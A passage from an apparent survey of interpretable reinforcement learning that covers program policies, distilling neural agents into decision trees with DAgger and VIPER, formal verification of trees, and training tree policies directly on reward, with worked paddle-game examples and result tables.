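Making the π-PRL program discrete halved its DoorKey score. Further training made up for the drop in DoorKey, but not in the two robot tasks. DiPRL outscored the final π-PRL program on all three tasks, although the relaxed program scored highest in Ant CrossMaze. Results for π-PRL varied widely between runs, so the exact size of its drops in score is uncertain.

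Discarded branches can't fully explain the loss in score. In HalfCheetah Hurdle, the π-PRL mixture had almost no entropy left before the final step, but its score collapsed anyway. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the switch from gradual to strict tests, which the formula above doesn't cover.

VIPER's trees did well on some easier tasks. In CartPole, the tree matched its teacher's perfect score, and in MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, it did slightly better than its teacher (−97.1 against −98.6). But in a lunar landing task, the tree scored 164 and its teacher 283. In the two robot tasks in the table, the teacher itself did badly, so the trees' low scores are weak evidence of how well VIPER copies a teacher. The trees had a maximum depth of six, and deeper ones might have been more accurate. DiPRL had the same depth limit, but each of its tests can combine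 every feature, as in the CartPole formula, which makes a single test more powerful but harder to read.

### Programs for scheduling

Hu, Zhang and Baier, who wrote *DiPRL*, also tested programs on job shop scheduling, a manufacturing problem, in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026). Each job consists of several operations that must run in order on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The program chooses between five simple rules that factories already use to pick the next job, such as starting the job with the most work remaining.

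The program bases this choice on five measures, including the share of machines that are free and how much the remaining operations vary in length. One learned program has two tests. The first is

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where ST is the variation in length. If all five measures are 0.5, the sum is 0.235, and the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9, the sum falls to −0.501. The program then goes on to its second test, which leads it to choose the job with the fewest operations left. A factory worker could check this with a calculator, but nothing in the program explains why the coefficient of ST should be −1.84.

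The system, ProRL, has no neural teacher. It randomly changes a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each version, and keeps the best one. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, its schedules took 1.02% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.06% for a neural agent that chose between the same five rules. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the gap was 9.14% for ProRL and only 0.02% for a conventional solver with an hour per problem. The program is therefore most competitive on large problems, where the solver also performs less well.

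ProRL searched for a new program for each problem, so these results don't show that one program would work well across a factory's changing workload. Neither this study nor *DiPRL* tested whether people understand the programs.

### Rules that describe a trained agent

Logical rules can also serve as a post-hoc explanation. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, trained neural agents and recorded their states and actions. The program ILASP then searched for a short set of rules that fits these records, built from predicates the researchers chose. The rules only describe the agent, because the neural network still chooses its actions.

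In one task, two robots deliver shelves in a simulated warehouse. One rule, which seems sensible, has a robot move forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. The full set of rules accounted for only about 30% of the robots' actions at the end of training. The rules did much better for loading a shelf than for moving around, perhaps because a robot can reach the same place by many sequences of moves.

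Veronese and colleagues call this measure the activation rate. It is the percentage of actions that the rules allow in the states where the agent took them. Rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%, so a high activation rate doesn't mean that the rules predict what the agent will do.

The researchers also compared rules from different stages of training. The rules kept changing after the agents' scores had levelled off, which suggests that the agents were still changing their behaviour. But the rules account for so few actions that some of the changes may come from the rules themselves rather than the agents.

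### What these policies explain, and where they break

When the policy itself is a set of rules, people can trace any action to the conditions that produced it and calculate what would have changed the action. They can also work out what the agent will do in a state it has never visited, and sometimes prove that a property always holds.

If we ignore walls, the landing-point policy never makes a move that puts a catchable ball out of reach. Let D be the distance from the paddle's centre to the landing point, and let n be the number of steps left. The paddle can still catch the ball if D < 2n + 4, because it moves 2 units per step and extends 4 units to either side. If D is at least 2, a step towards the landing point reduces both D and 2n by 2, so the inequality still holds. If D is less than 2, the paddle ends the step at most 2 units away, which is close enough to catch the ball.

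Verma and colleagues used software to prove similar properties of their driving programs. For example, they proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command can't change by more than 0.49 in a single step. This result covers the program's output, so proving that the car stays on the track would also require a mathematical model of the car and the track.

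Program length is one limit on these methods. Hu and colleagues capped ProRL's programs at a depth of four, partly because large programs are hard to understand. DiPRL's better scores tended to come with longer programs. In MountainCar, its programs had an average depth of 3.7, compared with 1.3 for π-PRL.

A policy also depends on the predicates available to it. NUDGE can use only those that people supply, while NLRL can invent its own, which people then have to interpret. The grammar matters too, since DiPRL's programs have no loops and so may miss the best policy for a task that requires repeated sequences of actions.

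Searching for a policy can also take a long time. NUDGE and PIRL both need a trained neural agent before the search starts. ProRL doesn't, and took about 22 minutes per problem on average, compared with 70 for the neural agent that chose between the same rules. But ProRL's programs only choose between five existing rules, which makes the search much easier. When Verma and colleagues removed the sketch and let PIRL search its whole programming language, 12 hours of searching didn't produce a program that could complete a lap.

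## Copying a neural policy into a decision tree

Searching for a program can take hours, but standard algorithms can quickly fit a decision tree to thousands of labelled examples. The simplest way to distil a neural policy into a tree is to record the states it visits and the actions it chooses, then fit the tree to predict the action from the state.

### Why the teacher's own games aren't enough

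Researchers call this method behaviour cloning. Its weakness is that the tree learns only from states the teacher visited. Suppose the teacher always gets the paddle to the landing point by the time the ball falls to height 3. The teacher then stays still in every recorded state with a low ball, so the tree can copy it perfectly in those states with one test: if the ball's height is 3 or less, stay.

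Now suppose the tree makes a mistake earlier, and the paddle is still 6 units from the landing point when the ball reaches height 3, two steps before it lands. Two moves towards the landing point would leave the paddle 2 units away, close enough for a catch, but the tree keeps the paddle still and misses. Its test was right in every state the teacher visited, because the teacher never had to catch up.

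Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how such errors can compound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy chooses a different action from the teacher in a fraction ε of the teacher's states. The chance that the copy leaves the teacher's path is at most Tε. After leaving, it may receive the full penalty on up to T steps, so the expected extra penalty can be as high as T²ε. For a 50-step game and a copy that agrees with the teacher 99% of the time, this bound is 50² × 0.01 = 25, half the maximum penalty. If each mistake affected only one step, the bound would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

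Quadratic growth is a worst case, and behaviour cloning often does better. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this growth can disappear if training penalises the copy for giving the teacher's action a low probability, instead of just counting wrong actions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the copies worse.

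However, their main results assume that the copy can represent the teacher exactly, which a small tree usually can't. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible, meaning that more examples won't remove it. A small tree can't avoid some mistakes, so it needs to learn to recover from them.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", lets the copy make mistakes during training and shows it what the teacher would do next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the algorithm, which in its simplest form works as follows:

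1. The teacher plays some games, and the first copy learns from them.
2. The copy plays. In every state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, but the game continues with the copy's action.
3. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones.
4. A new copy learns from the whole collection, and the process repeats from step 2. At the end, the algorithm keeps the best copy.

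In the paddle game, the second round would include low balls with the paddle 6 units away, labelled "move right" or "move left". The single test for low balls would no longer fit the examples, so the tree would have to add more tests. PIRL used the same idea to find driving programs. The method needs a teacher that can label any state on request, which is much easier for a neural network than for a human expert.

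With DAgger, the bound on lost reward becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in states that the copies visit and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can end the game, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

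### VIPER

DAgger treats every mistake alike, although many neural teachers also provide Q-values, which show how much a mistake would cost. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used this information in VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Play several games with the current tree. In the first round, the teacher plays instead.
2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action.
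3. Add the labelled states to the collection.
4. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions. V(s) is the expected return if the teacher plays from here, and the minimum is the return if the agent first takes the worst possible action.
5. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights.
6. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that picks the test that best separates the actions, then does the same on each side of the split.
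7. Repeat from step 1, and finally return the tree that did best in validation.

To calculate a weight, suppose the ball in the paddle game bounces back up after each catch, and the agent earns 1 for every step until it misses, with no discounting. In the original situation, with 50 steps left, the teacher can keep the ball in play to the end, so V is 50. Moving left loses the ball when it lands six steps later, so Q(left) is 6 and the weight is 50 − 6 = 44. Just after a catch, the ball is rising and every action still allows the next catch, so all the Q-values are equal, the weight is 0, and VIPER never selects that state for training.

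The weight depends on the worst action, regardless of which action the tree chooses. In the original situation, staying is as good as moving right, but if the teacher moves right, VIPER penalizes the tree as much for staying as for moving left.

The weights also make VIPER prioritize matching the teacher's score over matching its choices. Where the choice of action has little effect on the score, the tree's actions can differ from the teacher's, so the tree may be a poor guide to what the teacher does there.

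Bastani and colleagues prove that, with this kind of weighting, the copy's return falls short of the teacher's by at most the number of steps times the average weighted error, plus a term that hardly grows with the length of the task. Suppose a copy disagrees with the teacher in 2% of states over 50 steps, but only while the ball is rising. DAgger's bound gives every mistake the highest weight, which is at least 44 here, so it allows a loss of at least 44 × 50 × 0.02 = 44. The weighted error is 0 because the states where the copy disagrees have zero weight.

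They also construct a task where choosing the copy that disagrees least with the teacher gives the worse policy. One copy matches the teacher almost everywhere but misses a crucial action and receives no reward. The other takes a different route and disagrees with the teacher much more often, but receives almost as much reward as the teacher.

The proof requires a learning method with mathematical properties that CART lacks, so the bound gives reason to expect that the weights will help with decision trees but doesn't guarantee it.

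Some teachers have no Q-values, only a probability for each action. VIPER uses the logarithms of these probabilities instead. The logarithms show how strongly the teacher prefers one action to another, which may not match how much the choice affects the reward.

### How well the copies play

The table shows the 2018 results. The size counts both tests and leaves, so the three-node tree has one test and two possible actions.

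| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, DAgger's tree needed 7,967 nodes to score 21, about ten times as many as VIPER's. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20, so VIPER needed six times as many nodes to gain the last point. The Pong teacher played from images, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. A tree would have been far harder to build from pixels.

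Later results differ on how much the weights help. In an independent reproduction on toy Pong and cart-pole, also titled *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, VIPER's changes to DAgger improved performance. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no advantage in Atari Pong when they compared trees of the same size. They suggest that their teacher's Q-values may have been less accurate, or that their trees' more powerful tests made the weights less important. They also limited the number of leaves, while Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. Hu and colleagues found that VIPER's perfect scores in simple games don't carry over to lunar landing or DoorKey.

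The half-cheetah tree is large partly because the robot's actions are continuous. The teacher can apply any force to a joint, but each leaf of an ordinary tree has one fixed action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the difference a quantization error and points out that it changes how the machine moves. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), small errors in imitating continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the controlled system is stable.

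### What a tree lets people prove

A tree divides all possible states into regions, one for each leaf. The tests on the way to a leaf set the region's boundaries, and each test is a simple inequality. Software can therefore check a property for all the states in a region at once.

One such question is how much the inputs can change before the action does, which Bastani and colleagues call robustness. Suppose a small tree moves the paddle right if x > 15 and v_x > 0, and otherwise keeps it still. In the original situation, x is 18 and v_x is 1. The action would change if x fell by 3 or v_x fell by 1, so the paddle keeps moving right as long as no input changes by as much as 1. For a larger tree, the software measures the distance to the nearest state in each region with a different action and takes the shortest.

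For the 769-node Pong tree, this took less than 3 seconds for each of five states. Bastani and colleagues also ran Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, on the same states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. They trained a separate network for this comparison, because the Pong teacher played from images. The times are from 2018, so they are weak evidence of how fast current tools are.

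Robustness doesn't mean that the action is right. A tree that always moved left would be perfectly robust.

To prove that a tree never loses, the researchers used toy Pong, which is very similar to the paddle game. The field is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle extends 4 units to either side, and the ball bounces off the paddle and the other three sides. The proof works as follows:

1. Consider every state in which the ball is in the upper half and moving down, at between 1 and 2 units per step.
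2. Write each possible next state as a linear formula. This works because the tree's action is fixed within each region, and the ball either moves in a straight line or bounces.
3. Chain these formulas together for 40 steps, long enough for the slowest ball to fall and return.
4. Ask Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, to find a starting state from which the ball doesn't come back up.

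If no such state exists, the ball always returns to the upper half, and the same argument applies to every later fall.

Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the field, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, even though the tree had a perfect average score over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad and added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Z3 then found no more counterexamples. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem, but that changes the game instead of the policy. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

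The independent reproduction checked a larger tree in about 38 seconds. Its author also found that the published formula mistakenly used "or" instead of "and", so it would have been true for any tree. A NIPS reviewer of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) had raised the same problem.

Another reviewer objected that such a proof needs a full model of the environment, which is rarely available outside simple games. Bastani and colleagues couldn't attempt one for Atari Pong because they didn't have the exact rules for how the game changes from step to step. For cart-pole, they used a simplified version of the physics and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

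Trying to prove that a policy is safe or stable can also reveal flaws in one that has a perfect score. In another cart-pole test, the researchers wanted to show that the controller was stable, meaning that the system settles back at its balance point. The tree and its neural teacher both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a tree they could prove stable, the researchers had to use a different teacher, from control engineering, and the proof covered only starting states very close to balance.

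### Smaller trees that people can edit

Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, makes trees smaller by building oblique trees, whose tests can compare either one feature or the difference between two features with a number. In the paddle game, the test x − p > 0 checks whether the ball is to the right of the paddle. Approximating the landing point would still take many tests because it depends on four features.

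INTERPRETER also removes features that never change and converts the finished tree into a short Python program. Its 64-node programs matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games. They couldn't match the teacher in Tennis and failed to control two of the simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

Someone who can read the program can also correct it. In *Seaquest*, players are supposed to rescue divers, but the reward doesn't count rescued divers, so the agent had little reason to surface with them. Kohler and colleagues added one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. The share of games in which the agent rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. For *Tennis*, they trained a separate 32-node tree for each side of the net and wrote a rule to switch between them, which worked better than a single 64-node tree.

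Oblique tests can be hard to understand. The difference between two positions is a distance, but INTERPRETER can subtract any feature from any other. In a farming simulation, it copied a human expert's policy, which applies three doses of fertilizer 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program always chose the same actions as the expert, but it is much harder to follow than the expert's schedule. Its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from a nitrogen measurement.

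Another way to get a small tree is to prune a large one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compares three ways of pruning them. The first limits the tree's depth, and the second stops splitting a group of examples once nearly all of them have the same action. The third removes the nodes that the policy visits least often, then plays more games and restores any nodes whose removal lowers the score too much. The third method did best in most tasks.

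The table shows some of its results for a lunar lander with continuous controls.

| Leaves | Average score | Share of teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, so removing branches can help. The scores varied widely between games, with standard deviations of about 90 to 160, so small differences in the table mean little.

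Pruning by average score can be dangerous if rare situations matter. Suppose one branch saves the ball in a corner, a situation that comes up once in 1,000 games. Removing that branch would barely change the average, but a tree that never lost would now lose occasionally. Any proof about the original tree would have to be repeated after pruning. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves and left user studies for future work.

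### Does a large tree explain anything?

Many of the trees that researchers verify are far too large to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied into decision trees the neural policies of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and chose the same action as the neural policy it copied 97.9% of the time. Trees limited to a depth of 10 agreed 91.2% of the time.

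Such a tree can still explain a single decision. The drones' trees have a maximum depth of 15, so each action depends on at most 15 tests, which a computer can list for someone investigating a collision. However, the tests show only how CART divided the examples, and another tree could make the same choices with different tests.

A person can't form a general idea of the drone's behavior from 1,800 tests. Kohler and colleagues make the same point about VIPER's deeper trees, which people can't work through by hand. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts of the tree, with 8 to 15 nodes each, that lead to actions near a collision. An auditor could read these but would learn nothing about the rest of the policy. A proof may be more informative, since "this tree never loses the ball" describes the entire policy in one sentence.

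Small trees can also be unreadable if their features have no meaning. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) built trees for Atari games from 16 features, each a number that a neural network calculates from the screen. For one move in *Ms. Pac-Man*, the tree selects action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These steps are easy to follow, but nobody knows what the features represent. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and hope that vision-language models can supply meaningful features.

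They also cut the printed trees to a depth of three but report scores for the full trees, so readers see a simpler policy than the one tested.

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree's action in four states. The questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree begins by testing feature 13, so it is unclear how participants could have used the tree. Even if the questions gave the right features, the task would test whether people can follow a tree's steps, which is easier than understanding why those steps make sense in the game.

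### A proof about the copy is not a proof about the network

If the neural network stays in control, a proof about the tree doesn't show that the agent is safe. The toy Pong counterexample came from a flaw in the tree that the original network didn't share. A network can also have flaws that its tree lacks, and Bastani and colleagues note that theirs may have had other flaws they couldn't detect.

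A tree can score well without copying its teacher closely. In one of Ringer and Tokic's lunar landing tests, the tree averaged 233 and its teacher 149, so the two must have behaved differently. A tree can also agree with its teacher in most states and still score much lower. For one of ReShap's lunar landing agents, a decision tree agreed with the teacher in 78% of states but received 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which calculates each action's probability from a weighted sum of the features, agreed with the teacher in 73% of states and received 198.4% of its return.

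Farooq and Iqbal tried to calculate how far a proof about their trees applies to the original networks. If the tree and the network disagree in a fraction ε of decisions and a mission lasts H steps, the network's probability of a collision is at most

p_tree + Hε

where p_tree is the tree's probability of a collision. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, Hε is 4.2. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the bound is useless. To limit the difference to one percentage point over 200 steps, the tree would have to agree with the network 99.995% of the time.

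They therefore simulated 10,000 missions with the original networks. The table compares the results with the calculated probabilities for the trees.

| Outcome | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone leaves the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones reach all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures are close, perhaps because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were near each other. But the evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulations, and the trees do not strengthen it.

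The figures for the trees are also estimates. Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties, and the trees met the required threshold for 16, including all five safety properties. To make the calculation manageable, they considered the drones in pairs and modelled the others statistically, based on 1,000 recorded missions. They calculate that errors in this model could add as much as 1.68 percentage points to the collision probability for seven drones. That alone would exceed their 1% limit, although they say the total would still be well below it.

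The best response to these problems is to deploy the tree itself, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The network only helps to train the tree, so the network's flaws no longer matter once the tree replaces it. This is attractive because neural policies remain hard to verify. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still describes the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to using such policies.

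The decision tree often scores lower than the neural policy it copies. There was no drop in Pong, but on harder tasks the drop can be large. Ringer and Tokic's tree for the half-cheetah robot, with up to 1,024 leaves, scored 5,023, while the neural policy scored 8,898. For Walker2d, the scores were 1,815 and 3,917. A designer has to decide whether being able to check the policy justifies the lower score.

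A system that deploys the tree may still use a neural network to extract the features, as in ReShap. A proof that the tree acts safely then has to assume that those features are correct.

If the tree will control the agent, copying a network first may be unnecessary. Researchers have also trained trees directly on reward.

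## Training decision tree policies directly on reward

A tree that is too small to reproduce its teacher may do better by behaving differently. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* with a simulated three-lane road. The first lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward for each unit travelled. In the other two, each pothole subtracts 5 points. A strong policy weaves between the second and third lanes, but a tree needs many tests to copy this. A shallow tree that imitates it keeps hitting potholes, and would score more by staying in the first lane. In their experiments, shallow trees trained on reward used the first lane and outscored VIPER's trees of the same depth.

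The paddle game has the same problem. A tree of depth two, which has at most three tests, can't calculate the landing point. It can still catch many balls by choosing between two places to wait:

```
Is x > 15?
├─ yes: Is p > 21?
│       ├─ yes: stay
│       └─ no:  move right
└─ no:  Is p > 9?
        ├─ yes: move left
        └─ no:  stay
```

Here x is the ball's horizontal position and p is the paddle's. In the original situation, the paddle moves from 12 to 22, waits there, and catches the ball at 24. No sensible teacher plays like this, and the tree misses balls that a teacher would catch. If a ball falls straight down at x = 14, the paddle is already under it at 12, but the tree moves it left to 8 and misses. The tree also misses the fast ball that starts at x = 24 and lands at 6, because the paddle moves right for three steps before it turns back. From the two positions where it waits,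 the paddle can catch balls that fall straight down in only 16 of the field's 30 units.

Training such a tree on reward is hard for two reasons. First, neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change to each number would affect the result. Moving the tree's first threshold from 15 to 15.1 changes nothing for a ball at 18, so the gradient is zero. Second, a larger change can alter the rest of the game. With a threshold of 20, the paddle would start by moving left instead of right and would then reach different states, so the lower tests would be applied to states they weren't trained on.

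### Soft trees

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the zero gradients by using soft trees, whose tests let both branches contribute to the action, as in π-PRL. The "yes" branch gets the share

1 / (1 + e^(−α(β · s − φ)))

where s is the list of features, β gives each feature a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. The tree's action probabilities are an average over all the leaves, weighted by these shares. Every number now has a useful gradient, so PPO can train the tree like a neural network.

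People can't easily follow a decision that combines every path through the tree, so Silva and colleagues harden the tree after training. They reduce each test to a yes-or-no question about the feature with the largest weight, and they keep only the most probable action at each leaf.

Hardening can destroy what the tree has learned. Suppose a soft test in the paddle game is x − 0.9p > 0, which roughly checks whether the ball is to the right of the paddle. In the original situation the left-hand side is 7.2, and with α = 0.25 the "yes" branch gets 86% of the decision. Hardening drops the paddle's position because its weight is smaller. The remaining test, x > 0, is true almost everywhere on the field, so the tree almost always takes the "yes" branch, regardless of where the paddle is.

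The table shows average scores, where higher is better. In wildfire tracking, two drones follow two spreading fires. In the StarCraft II task, three units search for enemies and fight them. Silva and colleagues tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves.

| Policy | CartPole | Lunar lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree after hardening | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
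| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Copied tree | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Hardening barely lowered the reward in CartPole but lowered it by 186 points in lunar landing. The hardened trees outperformed the copied trees on all four tasks, but the copied trees were a weak baseline because Silva and colleagues made them by behaviour cloning instead of DAgger.

They also studied which learning algorithm suits soft trees, using a task with four states in a row and a tree with one threshold, whose best value is 2.5. With Q-learning, the updates cancelled out at five thresholds, so training could get stuck at a bad one. With a policy gradient, they cancelled out at only one, about 2.47. The example is tiny, but most later work on training trees by gradient also uses policy gradients.

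### Making each test an action

Topin and colleagues avoid soft tests by changing the problem instead of the tree. In an iterative bounding MDP, the agent sees only a lower and an upper bound on each feature. At each step it can either test a feature, which narrows the bounds but carries a small penalty, or make a move in the game, which resets them.

This example shows how an agent could produce the paddle tree above. Both positions run from 0 to 30, the ball is at x = 18, and the paddle is at p = 12.

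1. The agent starts with no information, so the bounds are 0 to 30 for both positions. It tests whether x > 15.
2. The answer is yes, and the bounds on x become 15 to 30. The agent now tests whether p > 21.
3. The answer is no, and the bounds on p become 0 to 21. The agent moves the paddle right.
4. The ball and paddle move, the bounds return to 0 to 30, and the agent starts again.

The agent's choice depends only on the bounds, so it always starts with the same test and always follows the same answers with the same next step, which makes its policy a decision tree. A program can write out the tree by looking up what the policy does with no information, then following both possible answers to each test until every path ends in a move. A neural network can do the learning, because the finished tree makes exactly the same choices and can replace it.

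The penalty for each test controls the size of the tree. At 0.01 per test, two tests before each of six moves add up to a penalty of 0.12, which is worth accepting for a catch that earns 1. At 0.1 per test, the total is 1.2, and the agent does better if it never tests anything.

The bounds are the same after every move, whether the paddle is about to catch the ball or has already lost it, so they don't indicate how much reward will follow. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second Q-function on the real features. They use it to help estimate future reward during training, but never to choose an action.

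CUSTARD was combined with three learning algorithms and compared with VIPER. In CartPole, with trees of depth two, all versions scored between 198.7 and 200 out of 200. In a task about making items in the right order, all the methods scored close to the best possible −4, but CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about 4 and VIPER's about 6. On the road with potholes, where the maximum is 50, the best version of CUSTARD scored 49.2 and VIPER scored 46.3. That version of CUSTARD used a nearest-neighbour model instead of a neural network, and its trees were slightly deeper than VIPER's. The PPO version of CUSTARD scored 45.4 with an average depth of 1, hardly more than an agent would get by never leaving the first lane.

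In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) found that this kind of failure is common. Actor-critic algorithms, such as PPO, train a policy together with a second model that estimates how good its actions are. They tested two of these algorithms on very easy problems that involved sorting 16 points into two classes, which a tree of depth two can do perfectly. Neither algorithm consistently found the best tree, and PPO often produced a tree with no tests. A test lowers the reward immediately and raises it later only if the right tests and actions follow, so early in training the agent learns to avoid testing.

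To find the cause, they replaced both neural networks with tables and calculated every value exactly. This version always found the best tree. With a neural network for the policy, training quickly settled on a worse tree, and with one for the Q-values, many runs failed. The method therefore works in principle, but the networks' approximation errors are enough to make it fail.

Tables work only for small trees. With five features, nine possible thresholds for each and two tests per move, the agent can encounter up to (2 × 9 × 5)² = 8,100 combinations of bounds, and with five tests, up to about 5.9 billion. Kohler and colleagues also found a more robust algorithm with a guarantee, but the proof covers only classification, where an action doesn't affect which example comes next. They describe the problem as open for tasks like the paddle game.

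### Keeping the tree hard during training

SYMPOL, by Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trains an ordinary tree, with one feature per test, by policy gradient. For every test, it stores a score and a threshold for each feature. It works as follows:

1. When the agent acts, each test uses the feature with the highest score.
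2. The test calculates the same S-shaped function as a soft tree, then rounds the result to 0 or 1. The agent follows one path to one leaf.
3. When PPO updates the tree, it ignores the rounding and uses the gradient of the smooth function.

Suppose the test is x > 15 and the ball is at 14. The smooth function gives 0.27, which rounds to 0, so the agent takes the "no" branch. The smooth function's gradient there is about 0.2, so if the "yes" branch looks better, the update lowers the threshold a little. The true gradient is zero, but this approximate one usually points in a useful direction.

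The root can still change suddenly and disrupt everything below it. To make this less likely, Marton and colleagues collect more play before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. They also use a neural network to estimate values, since that part doesn't need to be readable. Removing any of these measures lowered the scores.

The table shows average scores on five control tasks and the average number of nodes in the trees. DAgger produced the copied trees. VIPER did about as well as DAgger on the three tasks where it could run.

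| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 50.5 |
| Soft tree after hardening | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Copied tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
| Copied tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 | – |

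SYMPOL clearly beat the other trees in lunar landing and Pendulum, and did about as well as the best of them in Acrobot and mountain car. But in lunar landing it scored 298 points less than the neural network. Marton and colleagues say their method loses no information, which is true in that nothing changes between training and use, but a small tree may still be unable to do everything a network can.

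SYMPOL did better in grid worlds, where the features are objects in nearby squares and a test such as "is there lava ahead?" suits the task. In a grid world with lava to avoid, it scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network and 0.799 for the deeper copied tree. In some simpler grids, copying worked as well or slightly better.

SYMPOL's trees can also be much smaller than copied ones. Ringer and Tokic found that copied trees for a mountain car task grew to as many as 340 leaves when their size wasn't limited. SYMPOL's trees for mountain car had 23 nodes on average. The main rule in one of them is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed until the car can climb the hill.

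### Finding the best tree exactly

None of these methods can show that the tree it finds is the best of its size. The OMDT method in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) can show this for small problems, but it needs a complete model of the task, with every state and the probability of every transition.

The main quantity is x(s, a), which measures how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. OMDT maximises the total reward,

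Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

under two sets of constraints. The first makes the visits consistent, so that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, r(s, a) is the expected reward, and the sum on the right is over all previous states s′ and actions a. The second set of constraints describes a tree. Each test uses one feature and one threshold, each leaf has one action, and x(s, a) must be 0 unless the tree chooses a in s. The constraints account for how a change at the root alters the visits to every later state, an effect that destabilises gradient training.

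A standard optimisation program then searches for the best tree. It tracks the best tree found so far and an upper limit on what any tree could score. When the best tree's score reaches that limit, the tree is provably optimal.

Vos and Verwer tested trees of depth three, with up to seven tests, on 13 tasks. Within two hours, OMDT proved that its tree was optimal for that depth on seven of the tasks. On eight tasks, the tree performed nearly as well as the best policy of any kind. The table compares some of OMDT's results with VIPER's, where VIPER had a perfect teacher. Random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

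| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
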